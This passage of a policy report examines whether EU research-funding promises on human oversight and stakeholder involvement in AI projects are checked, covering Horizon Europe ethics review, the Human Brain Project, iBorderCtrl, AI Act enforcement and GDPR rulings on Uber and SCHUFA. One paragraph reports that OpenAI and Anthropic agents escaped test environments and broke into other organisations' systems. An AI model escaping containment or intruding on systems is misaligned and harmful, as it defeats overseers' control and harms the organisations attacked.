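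Horizon Europe makes the first exemption harder to rely on, because its evaluators reward a convincing plan for putting results to use. A team that plans to turn its prototype into a product can hardly claim that its sole purpose is science. It would have to rely on Article 2(8), which no longer applies once the product is launched.

Exempt projects must still follow other EU law, including the GDPR. Under Recital 25, all research should also meet recognised ethical and professional standards. The recital isn't legally binding, but a grant agreement can require researchers to meet those standards.

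### What earns points

Suppose a university, a software firm and the city apply together for a Horizon Europe grant to develop the fraud-flagging prototype. They promise to hold four workshops with benefit claimants and to have an investigator check every flag.

A grant proposal starts from the call text, which describes what the Commission wants to fund. In *HORIZON-WIDERA-2026-06-ERA-02*, a 2026 call listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the Commission asks for "broad participation" and for activities that reach large communities of stakeholders. That call is about training in research ethics, which is meant to reach a large audience. A call for AI systems may word the request differently or leave it out. If the call text includes participation, a team that ignores it risks a lower score, because evaluators judge proposals against the call.

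Outside scientific experts then score the proposal from zero to five on each of three criteria: excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of the implementation. A proposal normally needs at least three on each and ten in total to be considered for funding, and usually far more to be selected over competing proposals.

Engaging citizens, civil society and end users is a minor part of the excellence criterion. In the 2023–2025 work programme, it appears at the end of a clause on open science practices, qualified by "where appropriate", and open science is only one part of the methodology. The experts give one score for the whole criterion, so nobody can tell how much the four workshops added to it. But half a point can decide who gets funded in a close competition, so applicants have reason to mention workshops.

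The link with open science also affects what kind of engagement applicants have in mind. Open science includes citizen science, in which volunteers might count birds or classify photographs of galaxies, at little risk to themselves. Benefit claimants face more risk, because the prototype could one day leave them without rent money. The criterion covers both kinds of engagement and sets no minimum level of influence. A team that consults claimants about the layout of a form can cite the engagement in much the same way as a team that lets them set the threshold for an investigation, although a good evaluator may notice the difference.

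Karatzas, head of the Commission's research ethics sector, explains in the 2021 slides *Horizon Europe Research Ethics* that scientific experts must assess an AI system's technical robustness as part of the excellence criterion. Robustness includes accuracy, reliability, reproducibility, safety and resistance to attack, and corresponds to the second of the seven requirements in the Guidelines. Different experts assess human oversight, which is part of the first requirement.

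### What experts only clear

Applicants declare ethical problems in a table with categories such as animals, personal data and, since Horizon Europe began, AI. If they tick "yes" anywhere, they must write an ethics self-assessment explaining how they will deal with the problem.

The questions on AI resemble ALTAI's. One, nearly identical to a question in ALTAI, is whether the system could stigmatise or discriminate against people, for example because of their sex, age or disability. Another is whether the system influences human decisions. If it does, the team has to explain how people will stay in control, and the consortium would describe its investigator in that explanation. Karatzas lists human oversight among the mechanisms that a team must build into its system.

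Unlike ALTAI, the self-assessment has outside readers, and a bad answer can delay or stop the grant. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), each of the self-assessment's two sections is limited to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words), although applicants can add an annex. The consortium also has to fit its safeguards for personal data and workshop participants into this space.

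The workshops add to the ethics form. According to Fernandez-Ranada's slides for a Commission presentation, *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), people count as research participants whenever a project recruits or actively engages them. The consortium must therefore tick the box for research on humans and explain how it will obtain the claimants' consent. These protections are sensible, since claimants might fear that refusing an invitation from the city will affect their benefits. But a team that designs the same system without speaking to any claimants does not have to tick that box.

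The table shows who looks at the proposal and the project, and what can follow.

| Step | Who looks | At what | If they find a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evaluation | Outside scientific experts | The methodology, including engagement, and the AI's technical robustness | A lower score, and perhaps no grant |
| Ethics screening of shortlisted proposals | Ethics experts | The ethics table, the self-assessment and the rest of the proposal | An independent ethics adviser, a later check or a full assessment |
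| Ethics assessment of serious or complex cases | At least four external experts | Issues that the proposal does not handle well | Extra requirements or, at worst, no grant |
| Periodic and final reports | The funding body's project officer, sometimes with outside experts | Whether the team did what the contract describes | A smaller payment |
| Ethics checks, reviews and audits of selected projects | The Commission, with independent ethics experts | Whether the team kept its ethics obligations | Corrections, a smaller grant or termination |

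The city's prototype would probably need a full assessment, because Fernandez-Ranada gives the profiling of individuals as an example of a serious or complex issue. The panel could require the consortium to appoint an ethics adviser or submit more documents. It can find a proposal ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which is reserved for exceptional cases, so few applicants who respond to the panel need to fear refusal.

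Most proposals get a lighter check than they would have under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, when the experts who screened a proposal wrote requirements that became contractual obligations. The experts now mostly flag the issues and leave the team to deal with them, which Karatzas calls a "risk-based & trust-based approach". This avoids exchanging copies of routine consent forms. It also makes the funder rely more on the applicants' own description of what they will do.

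The scientific evaluation and the ethics review give applicants different incentives. The ethics experts do not rank proposals, so once a team's plan for human oversight is good enough to pass, improving it earns no more points. Better engagement with claimants can raise a proposal's score, but no panel has to approve it, and the ethics issues table does not list leaving claimants out. An ambitious applicant therefore has reason to work harder on describing workshops with claimants than on the oversight plan, which only has to be adequate.

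### What binds the team after it wins

Both paragraphs become part of the contract. Karatzas explains that the ethics self-assessment is included in the project description in the grant agreement and creates obligations, even if the experts added no requirements. The consortium is therefore obliged to keep its promise that an investigator will check every flag, although the AI Act may not apply to the prototype.

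According to the University of Bergen's *Research Ethics in Horizon Europe projects*, when a panel adds requirements, those due after the project starts become "ethics deliverables". These are documents that the team must submit by a fixed date, in a work package that the Commission's system creates automatically. Such a requirement is easy to check because somebody notices if the document is missing. The team must also report substantial new ethics issues, so if the consortium decided halfway through to test the prototype on live claims, it would have to tell the funder.

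Other EU-backed funding follows the same pattern. Horizon Europe co-funds Eurostars, a scheme for innovative small firms. Eureka's guide for Eurostars applicants, *How to perform your Ethics Self-Assessment* (2026), warns that the self-assessment may create binding obligations, which the funder may later check or audit.

Every funded team has to report on its work, but the word "may" makes ethics checks, reviews and audits optional, and only selected projects get one. A team that quietly drops its investigator could therefore finish the project without an ethics expert looking at it again. Random checks with real penalties can still deter breaches, as ticket inspections do on trains, but the effect depends on how often the checks happen and what inspectors do when they find a breach.

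The promise of four workshops is also binding, because the team must carry out the project as the contract describes it, and the funder can reduce the grant if it does not. How easily the promise can be enforced depends on its wording. If the consortium promised only to "involve stakeholders throughout the project", a project officer could hardly prove a breach, since one e-mail to a tenants' association might count. If it promised four workshops with 15 claimants each, and a report by month 18 on what the team changed as a result, the officer could check the attendance lists and read the report.

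A vague commitment is closer to a signal meant to attract funding, so a careful evaluator should give it less credit. Applicants may still prefer it because they can't breach it.

The form of payment can help ensure that planned workshops take place. Many Horizon Europe grants are now lump sums, which the funder pays for completed work packages without examining each expense. If the workshops have their own work package, skipping them puts that share of the money at risk. The team could lose less money by skipping them if they are one line in a large package on software development.

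The Commission also counts the projects in which citizens and end users help to create research content, which is one of the official indicators in the regulation that set up Horizon Europe. This number helps describe the programme, but it does not show whether a project kept its promises about participation, because a project in which claimants commented on a leaflet could count the same as one in which they changed the model.

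### The guidance of May 2026

The newest addition to the ethics review is the guidance on fundamental rights impact assessments that Mantelero wrote for the Commission's research ethics team. It extends these assessments to projects that are outside the AI Act or will never have a deployer with duties under Article 27. According to Politecnico di Torino, his university, Mantelero argued at a science conference in Katowice that ethics assessments of EU-funded AI projects need this addition.

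Rijo (2026) describes the method in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. A team rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The team does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. For the fraud-flagging system, the risk of discrimination might be very high and the risk to freedom of expression low. An average would make this look like a moderate problem and hide the harm to a single mother whose payments stop.

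Mantelero also explains why a data protection assessment is not enough. In theory it should cover all rights, but the people who write it tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms and pay limited attention to anything else.

Section II.3 of the guidance, on participation, is about a page long and sits between the explanation of risk analysis and the guidelines for researchers. Nothing in the guidance is compulsory. Its legal notice says that it is not official EU guidance and "cannot create any new obligations" for the Commission or other EU funding bodies. It adds that panels may judge similar projects differently.

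The guidance could still have some effect through the review panels. According to Rijo, its checklist for reviewers includes asking for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one. If a panel made that a requirement, the grant agreement would bind the consortium to it, whatever the status of the guidance. The panel could also require the consortium to include claimants in the assessment. The guidance is only a few months old, so it is not yet known whether panels will do this.

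The guidance is also out of date on the law. Its author consulted the websites it cites between January and May 2024, and Rijo notes that it does not mention the Digital Omnibus. The ratings do not depend on when the Act's rules apply, but a research team should look up those dates elsewhere. The European Commission is also collecting comments on a draft questionnaire for deployers, which is separate from this guidance.

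### A statement that someone follows up

*Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) asks why funders keep paying for harmful AI systems when so many organisations have published ethical principles. One of its examples is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally sick, so the algorithm cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half.

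They made two proposals to funders:

1. Applicants would write a "Trustworthy AI Statement" in the application, setting out what they will do to make their system trustworthy.
2. The funder would review the statement, and then monitor whether the project keeps to it.

Gardner and colleagues hope the statement will make applicants "stop and think" while they can still change the design. An applicant who had to explain what the data measure might have noticed that cost is a poor substitute for illness. Gardner and colleagues describe the idea as a nudge that needs wider regulation around it. They present it as a first outline, so there is no evidence yet that it improves projects.

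The second proposal matters more, because a statement that nobody follows up would itself be a funding signal. Horizon Europe's self-assessment and ethics checks already include a version of both proposals. But the programme lacks routine monitoring of every AI project, and a place where applicants must commit to stakeholder involvement in terms that somebody can check.

Funders that want to add this can draw on PRO-Ethics, an EU-funded project that produced a framework for involving stakeholders ethically in research funding, including in the evaluation of projects. CORDIS reports that the framework covers fairness, transparency, equality and privacy. A funder could use it, for instance, to invite a claimants' organisation to comment on whether the city's workshops made any difference.

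In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028–2034, under the same name. The current rules do not carry over automatically. Parliament and the Council will decide whether to keep the duty to submit an ethics self-assessment, because it comes from the regulation behind the present programme. The line about engaging citizens is in the annexes to a work programme, which the Commission adopts with a committee of member states, so the Commission could strengthen or drop it without a new law. The next programme would be a good time to strengthen it, for example by having applicants fill in a short table listing whom they will involve, when, and which decisions those people can change, and complete the same table again in the final report.

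## What funding data and project cases show

Records of funding calls and their results help test one half of the funding-signal claim, that promises of stakeholder involvement and human oversight win EU research grants. It is harder to find out whether anyone checks those promises afterwards, so a few well-documented projects have to represent the rest.

### Calls before and after the Guidelines

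Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, studied the EU's 2007–2020 funding for AI. Only 30.3% of the AI-related calls for proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*.

The share of calls that mention ethics is low if ethics helps proposals win funding. About 70% of the calls gave applicants no sign that it would, although the programmes did have an ethics review. Even the calls that mention ethics may not cover human oversight or stakeholder involvement, since one sentence on privacy is enough to count as a mention. Over 20% of the AI calls were for pure technology development with no clear area of application, so applicants would have struggled to identify whom to involve.

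Civil society organisations had no part in designing the programmes and no incentive to join applications. For instance, a tenants' association could not have argued that the EU should prioritise funding tools that find unclaimed benefits over tools that find fraud. For most of this period, promising to involve such an association probably did little to improve an applicant's chances of funding.

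Eticas found that officials spent considerable time checking whether projects fulfilled their contracts, but did not assess how the funded AI affected society or the economy. Contract checks can cover promised workshops with benefit claimants, but according to Eticas, nobody examined whether the finished system treated claimants any better.

More than 12 of the 14 years that Eticas studied came before the expert group published the Guidelines in April 2019, so the 30.3% is best read as a baseline. The fund that commissioned the study has an interest in the result, because it supports civil society groups and one of the study's recommendations is to give such groups a role in funding. But Eticas published its dataset, so others can repeat the count.

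ALLAI's *Horizon Europe*, a web page offering the Dutch organisation's services to applicants, gives a very different picture. ALLAI writes that "virtually all" AI-related calls under Horizon Europe require projects to align with the Guidelines. Its founders belonged to the expert group, so they know the text well, but they also sell help with it, up to running a full work package. ALLAI's services include "organisation of stakeholder involvement". The page lists 13 calls from 2021 and 2022, on subjects from disinformation to robot cognition, but quotes none of them.

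The full text of one later call partly supports ALLAI's claim. In a 2024 topic on explainable and robust AI, the Commission told applicants to help make AI "meet the requirements of Trustworthy AI" and to adopt ethics principles from the early stages of design. The topic used the expert group's vocabulary without naming the Guidelines. It did not mention human oversight or ask applicants to involve affected people, though the introduction to that part of the work programme refers to "two-way engagement" and to empowering end-users and workers. Horizon Europe's guidance on the ethics self-assessment only "strongly encourages" applicants who work on AI to use ALTAI, which is weaker than ALLAI's "require".

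One call is not enough to test ALLAI's claim about virtually all calls. That would require coding the whole set, as Eticas did for the earlier programmes. If ALLAI is roughly right, ethics went from a topic in under a third of AI calls to a standard clause in nearly all of them. Applicants would then have a greater need to include a statement about trustworthy AI, but it would be less useful for telling them apart.

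### Why nobody can count the promises

There is no list of every AI project the EU has funded, so what each promised about participation and oversight can't be directly compared with what happened. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a report for the think tank Open Future, found no consistent EU-wide method for tagging AI spending. Horizon Europe has no separate budget line for AI and funds it through many parts of the programme. According to *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), Open Future's guest article for EDRi, the European Court of Auditors pointed out the missing tags in 2024, and the Commission rejected its recommendation.

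Researchers can sort projects by keyword instead, but keywords can mislead. In *Putting money where your mouth is?*, Warso and Baumgartner (2025) examined the 25 best-funded projects in the part of Horizon Europe that covers digital technology, industry and space. Keywords placed two of them in a "public" category, which includes public services. From the project descriptions, the researchers found only one project developing something that could directly benefit the public, a fund for open-source internet software. The other 24 mostly served industry, which is partly what that budget is for. Two projects are too few to give an error rate, but the example shows why a count of projects labelled "human-centred" or "participatory" would be weak evidence of what those projects do.

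Warso and Baumgartner also describe funding calls that specify a technology before anyone has identified a need. In one, under the separate Digital Europe programme, the Commission sought "VR/AR worlds" for local communities while stating that the specific uses had yet to be defined. Even if the winning team held excellent workshops on what to do in a virtual town square, residents would have no way to choose something else, such as a better bus timetable.

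Warso and Keseru report that the language of EU policy has since moved from ethics and fundamental rights towards competitiveness and sovereignty. Meanwhile, the target for AI investment has risen from €20 billion to €200 billion, most of it private money that has not yet materialised. The shift in language provides a test of the funding-signal claim. If applicants write about participation only because funders favour it, they should stop once funders favour sovereignty instead.

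### Three winners out of 131

The 2024 topic on explainable and robust AI, which required every applicant to make the same promise, drew 131 proposals, of which 92 scored above the quality threshold and 3 were chosen for funding. These figures come from the Commission's results notice, which DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2024) reproduces. A second copy, in Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02* (2024), gives the same figures and also covers the other three topics in the call.

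| Topic | Submitted | Above threshold | Chosen for funding | Score needed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03-01 | 27 | 19 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 03-02 (explainable and robust AI) | 131 | 92 | 3 | 15 |
| 03-03 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 03-04 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 |

The three winners needed full marks on every criterion. Another 11 proposals scored at least 14 but did not win. Applicants requested a total of €673 million for the 92 proposals above the threshold, while the budget for all four topics was €72.5 million.

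Any team that had read the call knew that it had to promise trustworthy AI, and presumably all 92 did. If so, the promise can't explain why 3 of them won. But leaving it out could easily have lost a team half a point, which was enough here to miss out on funding.

Competition in the 2024 topic was unusually strong, with only about 3% of the proposals that passed the threshold receiving funding. Across Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2024, 54% of eligible proposals passed the threshold and around 30% of those were funded, according to Agence Europe's *Interest in Horizon Europe framework programme remained strong*. Business Finland's *Call specific success rates* (2026) lists a 2021 call in the same series as the 2024 topic, in which 46 of 193 proposals were funded. When competition is this strong, a well-argued plan for involving people can make more difference, because evaluators are choosing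 among proposals with visibly different scores.

Two independent observers watched the evaluation of three of the topics, including this one, and rated its quality as "very good". They recommended a better gender balance among the experts and more breaks in online meetings. Their job was to verify the procedure, so their report is good evidence that the scoring was fair, but it is not evidence of whether the winners later did what they had promised.

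### What would make a promise informative

A promise separates serious teams from indifferent ones only if it costs the indifferent ones more. If the consortium that wants to build a fraud-flagging prototype for the city promises workshops with claimants, its chance of winning might rise from 10% to 12%. The grant is worth €600,000 to the team, and the workshops cost €120,000. A serious team expects to save €50,000 of that cost because claimants will point out flaws before the engineers build them in. An indifferent team saves nothing because it ignores what claimants say.

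The table shows what each team can expect to gain from applying, assuming the serious team keeps its word even if nobody checks. All the figures are invented.

| Team | No promise | Promise that nobody checks | Promise that the funder enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | €60,000 | €63,600 | €63,600 |
| Indifferent | €60,000 | €72,000 | €57,600 |

If nobody checks, both teams promise the workshops, and the indifferent team gains more because it never has to hold them. If the funder enforces the promise, the indifferent team does better by leaving it out, so an evaluator who reads the promise has some evidence that the team is serious. An enforced promise is worth making if its net cost is below *dV*/(*p* + *d*), where *p* is the chance of winning without it, *d* is what the promise adds to that chance, and *V* is the value of the grant. Here the limit is €100,000, which is above the serious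 team's net cost of €70,000 and below the indifferent team's €120,000.

The advantage of an unchecked promise also disappears once every rival makes it, as in the 2024 topic.

The city's consortium could back its promise with commitments that an indifferent team would hesitate to sign. It could give a tenants' association its own share of the budget and the right to publish its comments. For human oversight, it could commit to a trial in which investigators have to catch a set number of deliberately wrong flags, and to publishing the result whatever it is.

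A drawback of making promises expensive is that a large software firm can afford to spend €120,000 on a promise it doesn't mean, while a small charity may be unable to afford a sincere one. Funders would probably do better to insist on promises that somebody can check, which need not cost much.

### An ethics check inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme in neuroscience and computing, received more than €400 million from the EU and had over 100 partner organisations. It began in 2013, six years before the Guidelines, so it can't have won its funding by promising to follow them. After an ethics review in January 2021, the project had to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness and how people would keep meaningful control over important decisions.

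The project's ethics and society group turned ALTAI into an online survey and sent it to all parts of the project in October 2021. It analysed 115 responses in detail:

- 75 researchers said that they did not work with AI, and the survey ended there for them.
- 26 worked with AI but did not consider their system "significant", meaning designed to interact with humans in a way that may affect individuals or society. The survey ended there for them too.
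- 14 answered the questions on risks and safeguards.

The researchers decided for themselves whether their work needed scrutiny, and most decided it did not. They may well have been right, given how much basic neuroscience the project involved. But the survey would not have revealed cases where researchers misjudged their own systems.

Of the 14 respondents, six described their system as having a human in the loop, three a human on the loop and three a human in command, while two called theirs self-learning or autonomous. Four said that their system could affect human agency or autonomy. As a safeguard, one pointed to the user agreement, and another wrote that clinicians would review the results and make the final decision. Both safeguards rely on the system's later users for oversight. One researcher, when asked how they had integrated ethics into development, replied, "not at all. We are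 training a feed-forward neuronal network. No ethical concerns".

This is partly because of the questions. At the research stage, nobody can know every use of a brain model, and several respondents said that the risks depended on the application. The group concluded that ALTAI gives little guidance on which uncertain consequences deserve attention, or on when a safeguard is good enough. The group also acknowledged that it had surveyed individuals, although the expert group had advised having mixed teams discuss the questions.

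The group delivered its report to the Commission on 31 December 2021. The group did not report that anyone had redesigned an AI system as a result. The people whose brain scans or treatment might in future depend on these systems did not take part in the survey.

For human oversight, this case counts against the simple version of the funding-signal claim. Eight years after the project started, the funder asked a question that was not part of the original agreement and got an answer by a deadline. But the answer was a document, and its substance was self-reported by the respondents. An expert group visiting two or three of the 14 systems would have been a stronger check, and perhaps a cheaper one than surveying a whole project of more than 500 people.

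### iBorderCtrl and the sealed ethics reports

iBorderCtrl was an EU research project on automated lie detection at the border. Software would study a traveller's face during an interview and look for tiny expressions that supposedly give liars away. The EU's Research Executive Agency signed the grant agreement in 2016, and the EU contributed about €4.5 million, according to Patrick Breyer's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*.

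Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who became a member of the European Parliament, sued the agency in March 2019 for access to the project's documents. In the complaint, he cited a test in which 30 people told the truth or lied about packing a suitcase (Breyer, 2019). On average, the software recognised 75.5% of the true answers and 73.6% of the false ones. If those rates applied to travellers rather than to single answers, and 10 in every 1,000 travellers were lying, the software would flag about 7 liars and 243 honest people.

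The complaint also lists a first report by the project's ethics adviser. The consortium had already submitted it to the Commission, which funded the project, but had marked it confidential, so the public could not read it.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled in December 2021. As the case digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union explains, Breyer won on some points and lost on others:

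- The agency had wrongly ignored his request for documents on how it had authorised the project.
- A "confidential" stamp was not enough to keep a document secret. The agency had to examine each one.
- The agency had to release passages on general questions that would arise whatever the design of the system.
- It could withhold passages that it had rightly treated as commercially sensitive, because Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in them. The court did not extend the duty to release to assessments of the project's own legal and ethical implications.

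The line between what is released and what is redacted matters to anyone who wants to test a funding signal. If a tenants' association asked for the ethics adviser's report on the city's fraud-flagging prototype, it might receive several pages on data protection law in general, with the adviser's view of the prototype's effect on single mothers redacted.

Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, but it corrected one point in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had reasoned that the participants were obliged to respect fundamental rights. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the Court of Justice answered that such an obligation creates no presumption that anyone has complied with it, and can't justify refusing documents that would let people check compliance. The correction is useful to later applicants, but it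 did not change the outcome for Breyer because the rest of the General Court's reasoning was enough to support its judgment.

The meaning of the released documents is disputed. In his press release *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer says they prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. Breyer was the claimant and campaigns against such technology, so this is one side's reading. If he is right, the ethics work was real and the funder had it on file, but it had too little influence on the project. A promise of that kind is not an enforced rule, but because somebody did check, it is not quite a funding signal either.

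The project also began before the Guidelines, so it can't be used to judge how well they work, but it does show why so little evidence of checks is published.

### Projects in which users changed something

Descriptions of funded projects are poor evidence of how much influence users have. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from the agency that runs these grants, presents six projects. One, TRUMAN, works on defending AI systems against attacks and aims to involve people in improving its models. Another, AIXPERT, plans to combine AI agents with real-time human feedback and apply the result to recruitment, among other fields. The agency describes what the teams intend but does not name a decision that a user changed in any of the six projects. This is normal for a conference announcement, but people tend to conclude from such texts that EU projects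 are participatory.

Consultation did have a small effect in the Human Brain Project. Before sending out the survey, the ethics group consulted AI researchers in the project, who would have to answer it, and changed ALTAI's questions over several rounds as a result. The researchers influenced the questionnaire as its users. They were not the people whom the project's AI might affect, and their input did not change the technology.

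The LEGO case is a clearer example of a change to the technology itself, since the hardware was changed after workers rejected augmented-reality glasses. It is not evidence that a grant condition leads to such changes, because the workers had an employer who wanted the tool to work. Benefit claimants involved in a research prototype have no such ally, so the wording of the grant matters more for them.

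### What would count against the claim

Three findings would count against the funding-signal claim as it applies to stakeholder involvement. The most damaging would be a record of funders cutting or ending grants because teams had dropped their promised workshops, since even a few such cases would be enough to make other teams careful. The second would be final reports that regularly named decisions outsiders had changed, especially where the changes required extra time or money from the team. The third would be applicants who kept budgeting for participation after the calls had stopped asking for it.

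On human oversight, the Human Brain Project's report is already evidence against the claim. The evidence would be much stronger if it showed that a review panel had sent back an inadequate account and that the team had then changed its system.

The claim would gain support if researchers compared proposals with final reports and found that promised activities were often dropped while the funder still paid in full. The 46 projects from the 2021 call would be a reasonable place to start, because many should be finishing about now. Researchers would need the grant agreements as well as the public summaries, and would probably have to request each agreement separately. Since agencies can black out commercially sensitive parts, researchers should ask for basic factual records, such as the list of promised workshops and the dates they took place.

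## What regulators and courts have enforced

The AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine anyone for breaching them. The closest evidence comes from cases under older laws, in which courts had to decide whether a human reviewer had really made a decision.

### Who can act

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also removes unsafe toys from sale, supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code among their powers. The authorities can also demand corrections and impose penalties. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) add that an authority can have a system taken off the market.

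Providers certify nearly all the listed high-risk systems themselves, so an inspector may be the first outsider to check whether recruiters can overrule a CV-screening tool in practice.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the Digital Omnibus, it also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If a model developer sold a CV-screening tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise a logistics company that used the tool.

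Article 77 lets bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documentation produced under the Act if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to have a system tested. They can't impose fines under the Act, but an equality body could use what it learns in a discrimination case. Lewis and colleagues point out that it is unclear how these bodies will share the work with market surveillance authorities, or how much weight a deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment will carry.

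Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. A tenants' association could complain about a city's fraud-flagging system without finding a claimant willing to be named. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the association a decision. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if the data protection authority does not handle their complaint.

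Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two. Article 101 sets the maximum fines for general-purpose models.

| Duty | Enforceable in December 2026? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the bans (Article 5) | Yes | €35 million or 7% |
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Left to national law |
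| Tell people about chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50) | Yes | €15 million or 3% |
| Manage the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | Yes, by the Commission | €15 million or 3% |
| Design for human oversight and assign competent overseers (Articles 14 and 26) | No | €15 million or 3% |
| Inform workers and applicants about high-risk systems (Article 26) | No | €15 million or 3% |
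| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | No | Left to national law |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Probably not, since the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet | Left to national law |

Each member state also decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined. The logistics company could therefore pay millions for poor oversight of its CV-screening tool, while the city might pay nothing for equally poor oversight of its fraud-flagging system.

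### How many authorities are working

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A tracker run by the Future of Life Institute shows that, by 17 June 2026, nine had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. Another 12 had named only one of the two authorities, or had a draft law or an announcement, and six had named neither. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were among the 12. All 27 had named their Article 77 bodies.

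Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March. A stored copy of that list marked three of them as provisional. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities by September across 30 countries, including the three non-EU countries of the European Economic Area. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, presumably counts every existing inspectorate for regulated products.

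Nine is the most useful of these figures, but an authority can exist in law without being ready to take complaints. Denmark was one of the nine, yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August 2026 its government still had not decided who would supervise the rules on chatbots and deepfakes, which had already started to apply. A bill to settle this had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. In June, therefore, probably fewer than nine states could enforce every duty then in force, though some will have caught up since.

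No national authority is known to have fined anyone under the Act, but some work is going on out of public view. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that member states compared their experiences with market surveillance and the Act's bans at an AI Board meeting on 18 November.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been more active on general-purpose models. It first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments in the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. In November it asked for more detail. Uuk lists the subjects: how many incidents there had been, where they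 had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to press reports that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent questions and is assessing the answers. Whether the Act covers the incidents is also disputed, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The counterargument is that the incidents reveal poor risk assessment by companies that do have models on the market.

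These questions show that someone is checking compliance with part of the Act. They concern how developers control their own models, not whether a recruiter can overrule a ranking, so they are not evidence that anyone enforces Article 14. They also do not cover whether a developer consulted anyone.

The Commission's capacity is also limited. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and said they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Under a non-binding recital of the Omnibus, the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff.

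### When human review is only a formality

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. When a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Companies can avoid the article by having an employee decide, so courts have had to determine when an employee has actually made the decision.

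On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions to close the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the staff's role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". In October 2023, a court held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalty payments because it had not fully complied. The appeal court also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how its automated decisions worked, including deductions from drivers' earnings.

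The Uber ruling is a useful guide to the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers under Article 26(2) of the AI Act. An inspector could similarly ask what the logistics company's recruiters knew about a case and whether their review ever changed the outcome. The ruling is less useful for Article 14, which binds the vendor, because a vendor can build a working override button even if the company's recruiters never have time to press it.

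In the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case then went back to a German court to examine whether national law provided a valid exception.

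A vendor that ranks applicants on its own servers and sends employers the results is in much the same position as SCHUFA. It can't assume that its scores fall outside Article 22 just because a recruiter receives them. The ruling is less relevant to a vendor that sells software for employers to run themselves, because that vendor does not score anyone.

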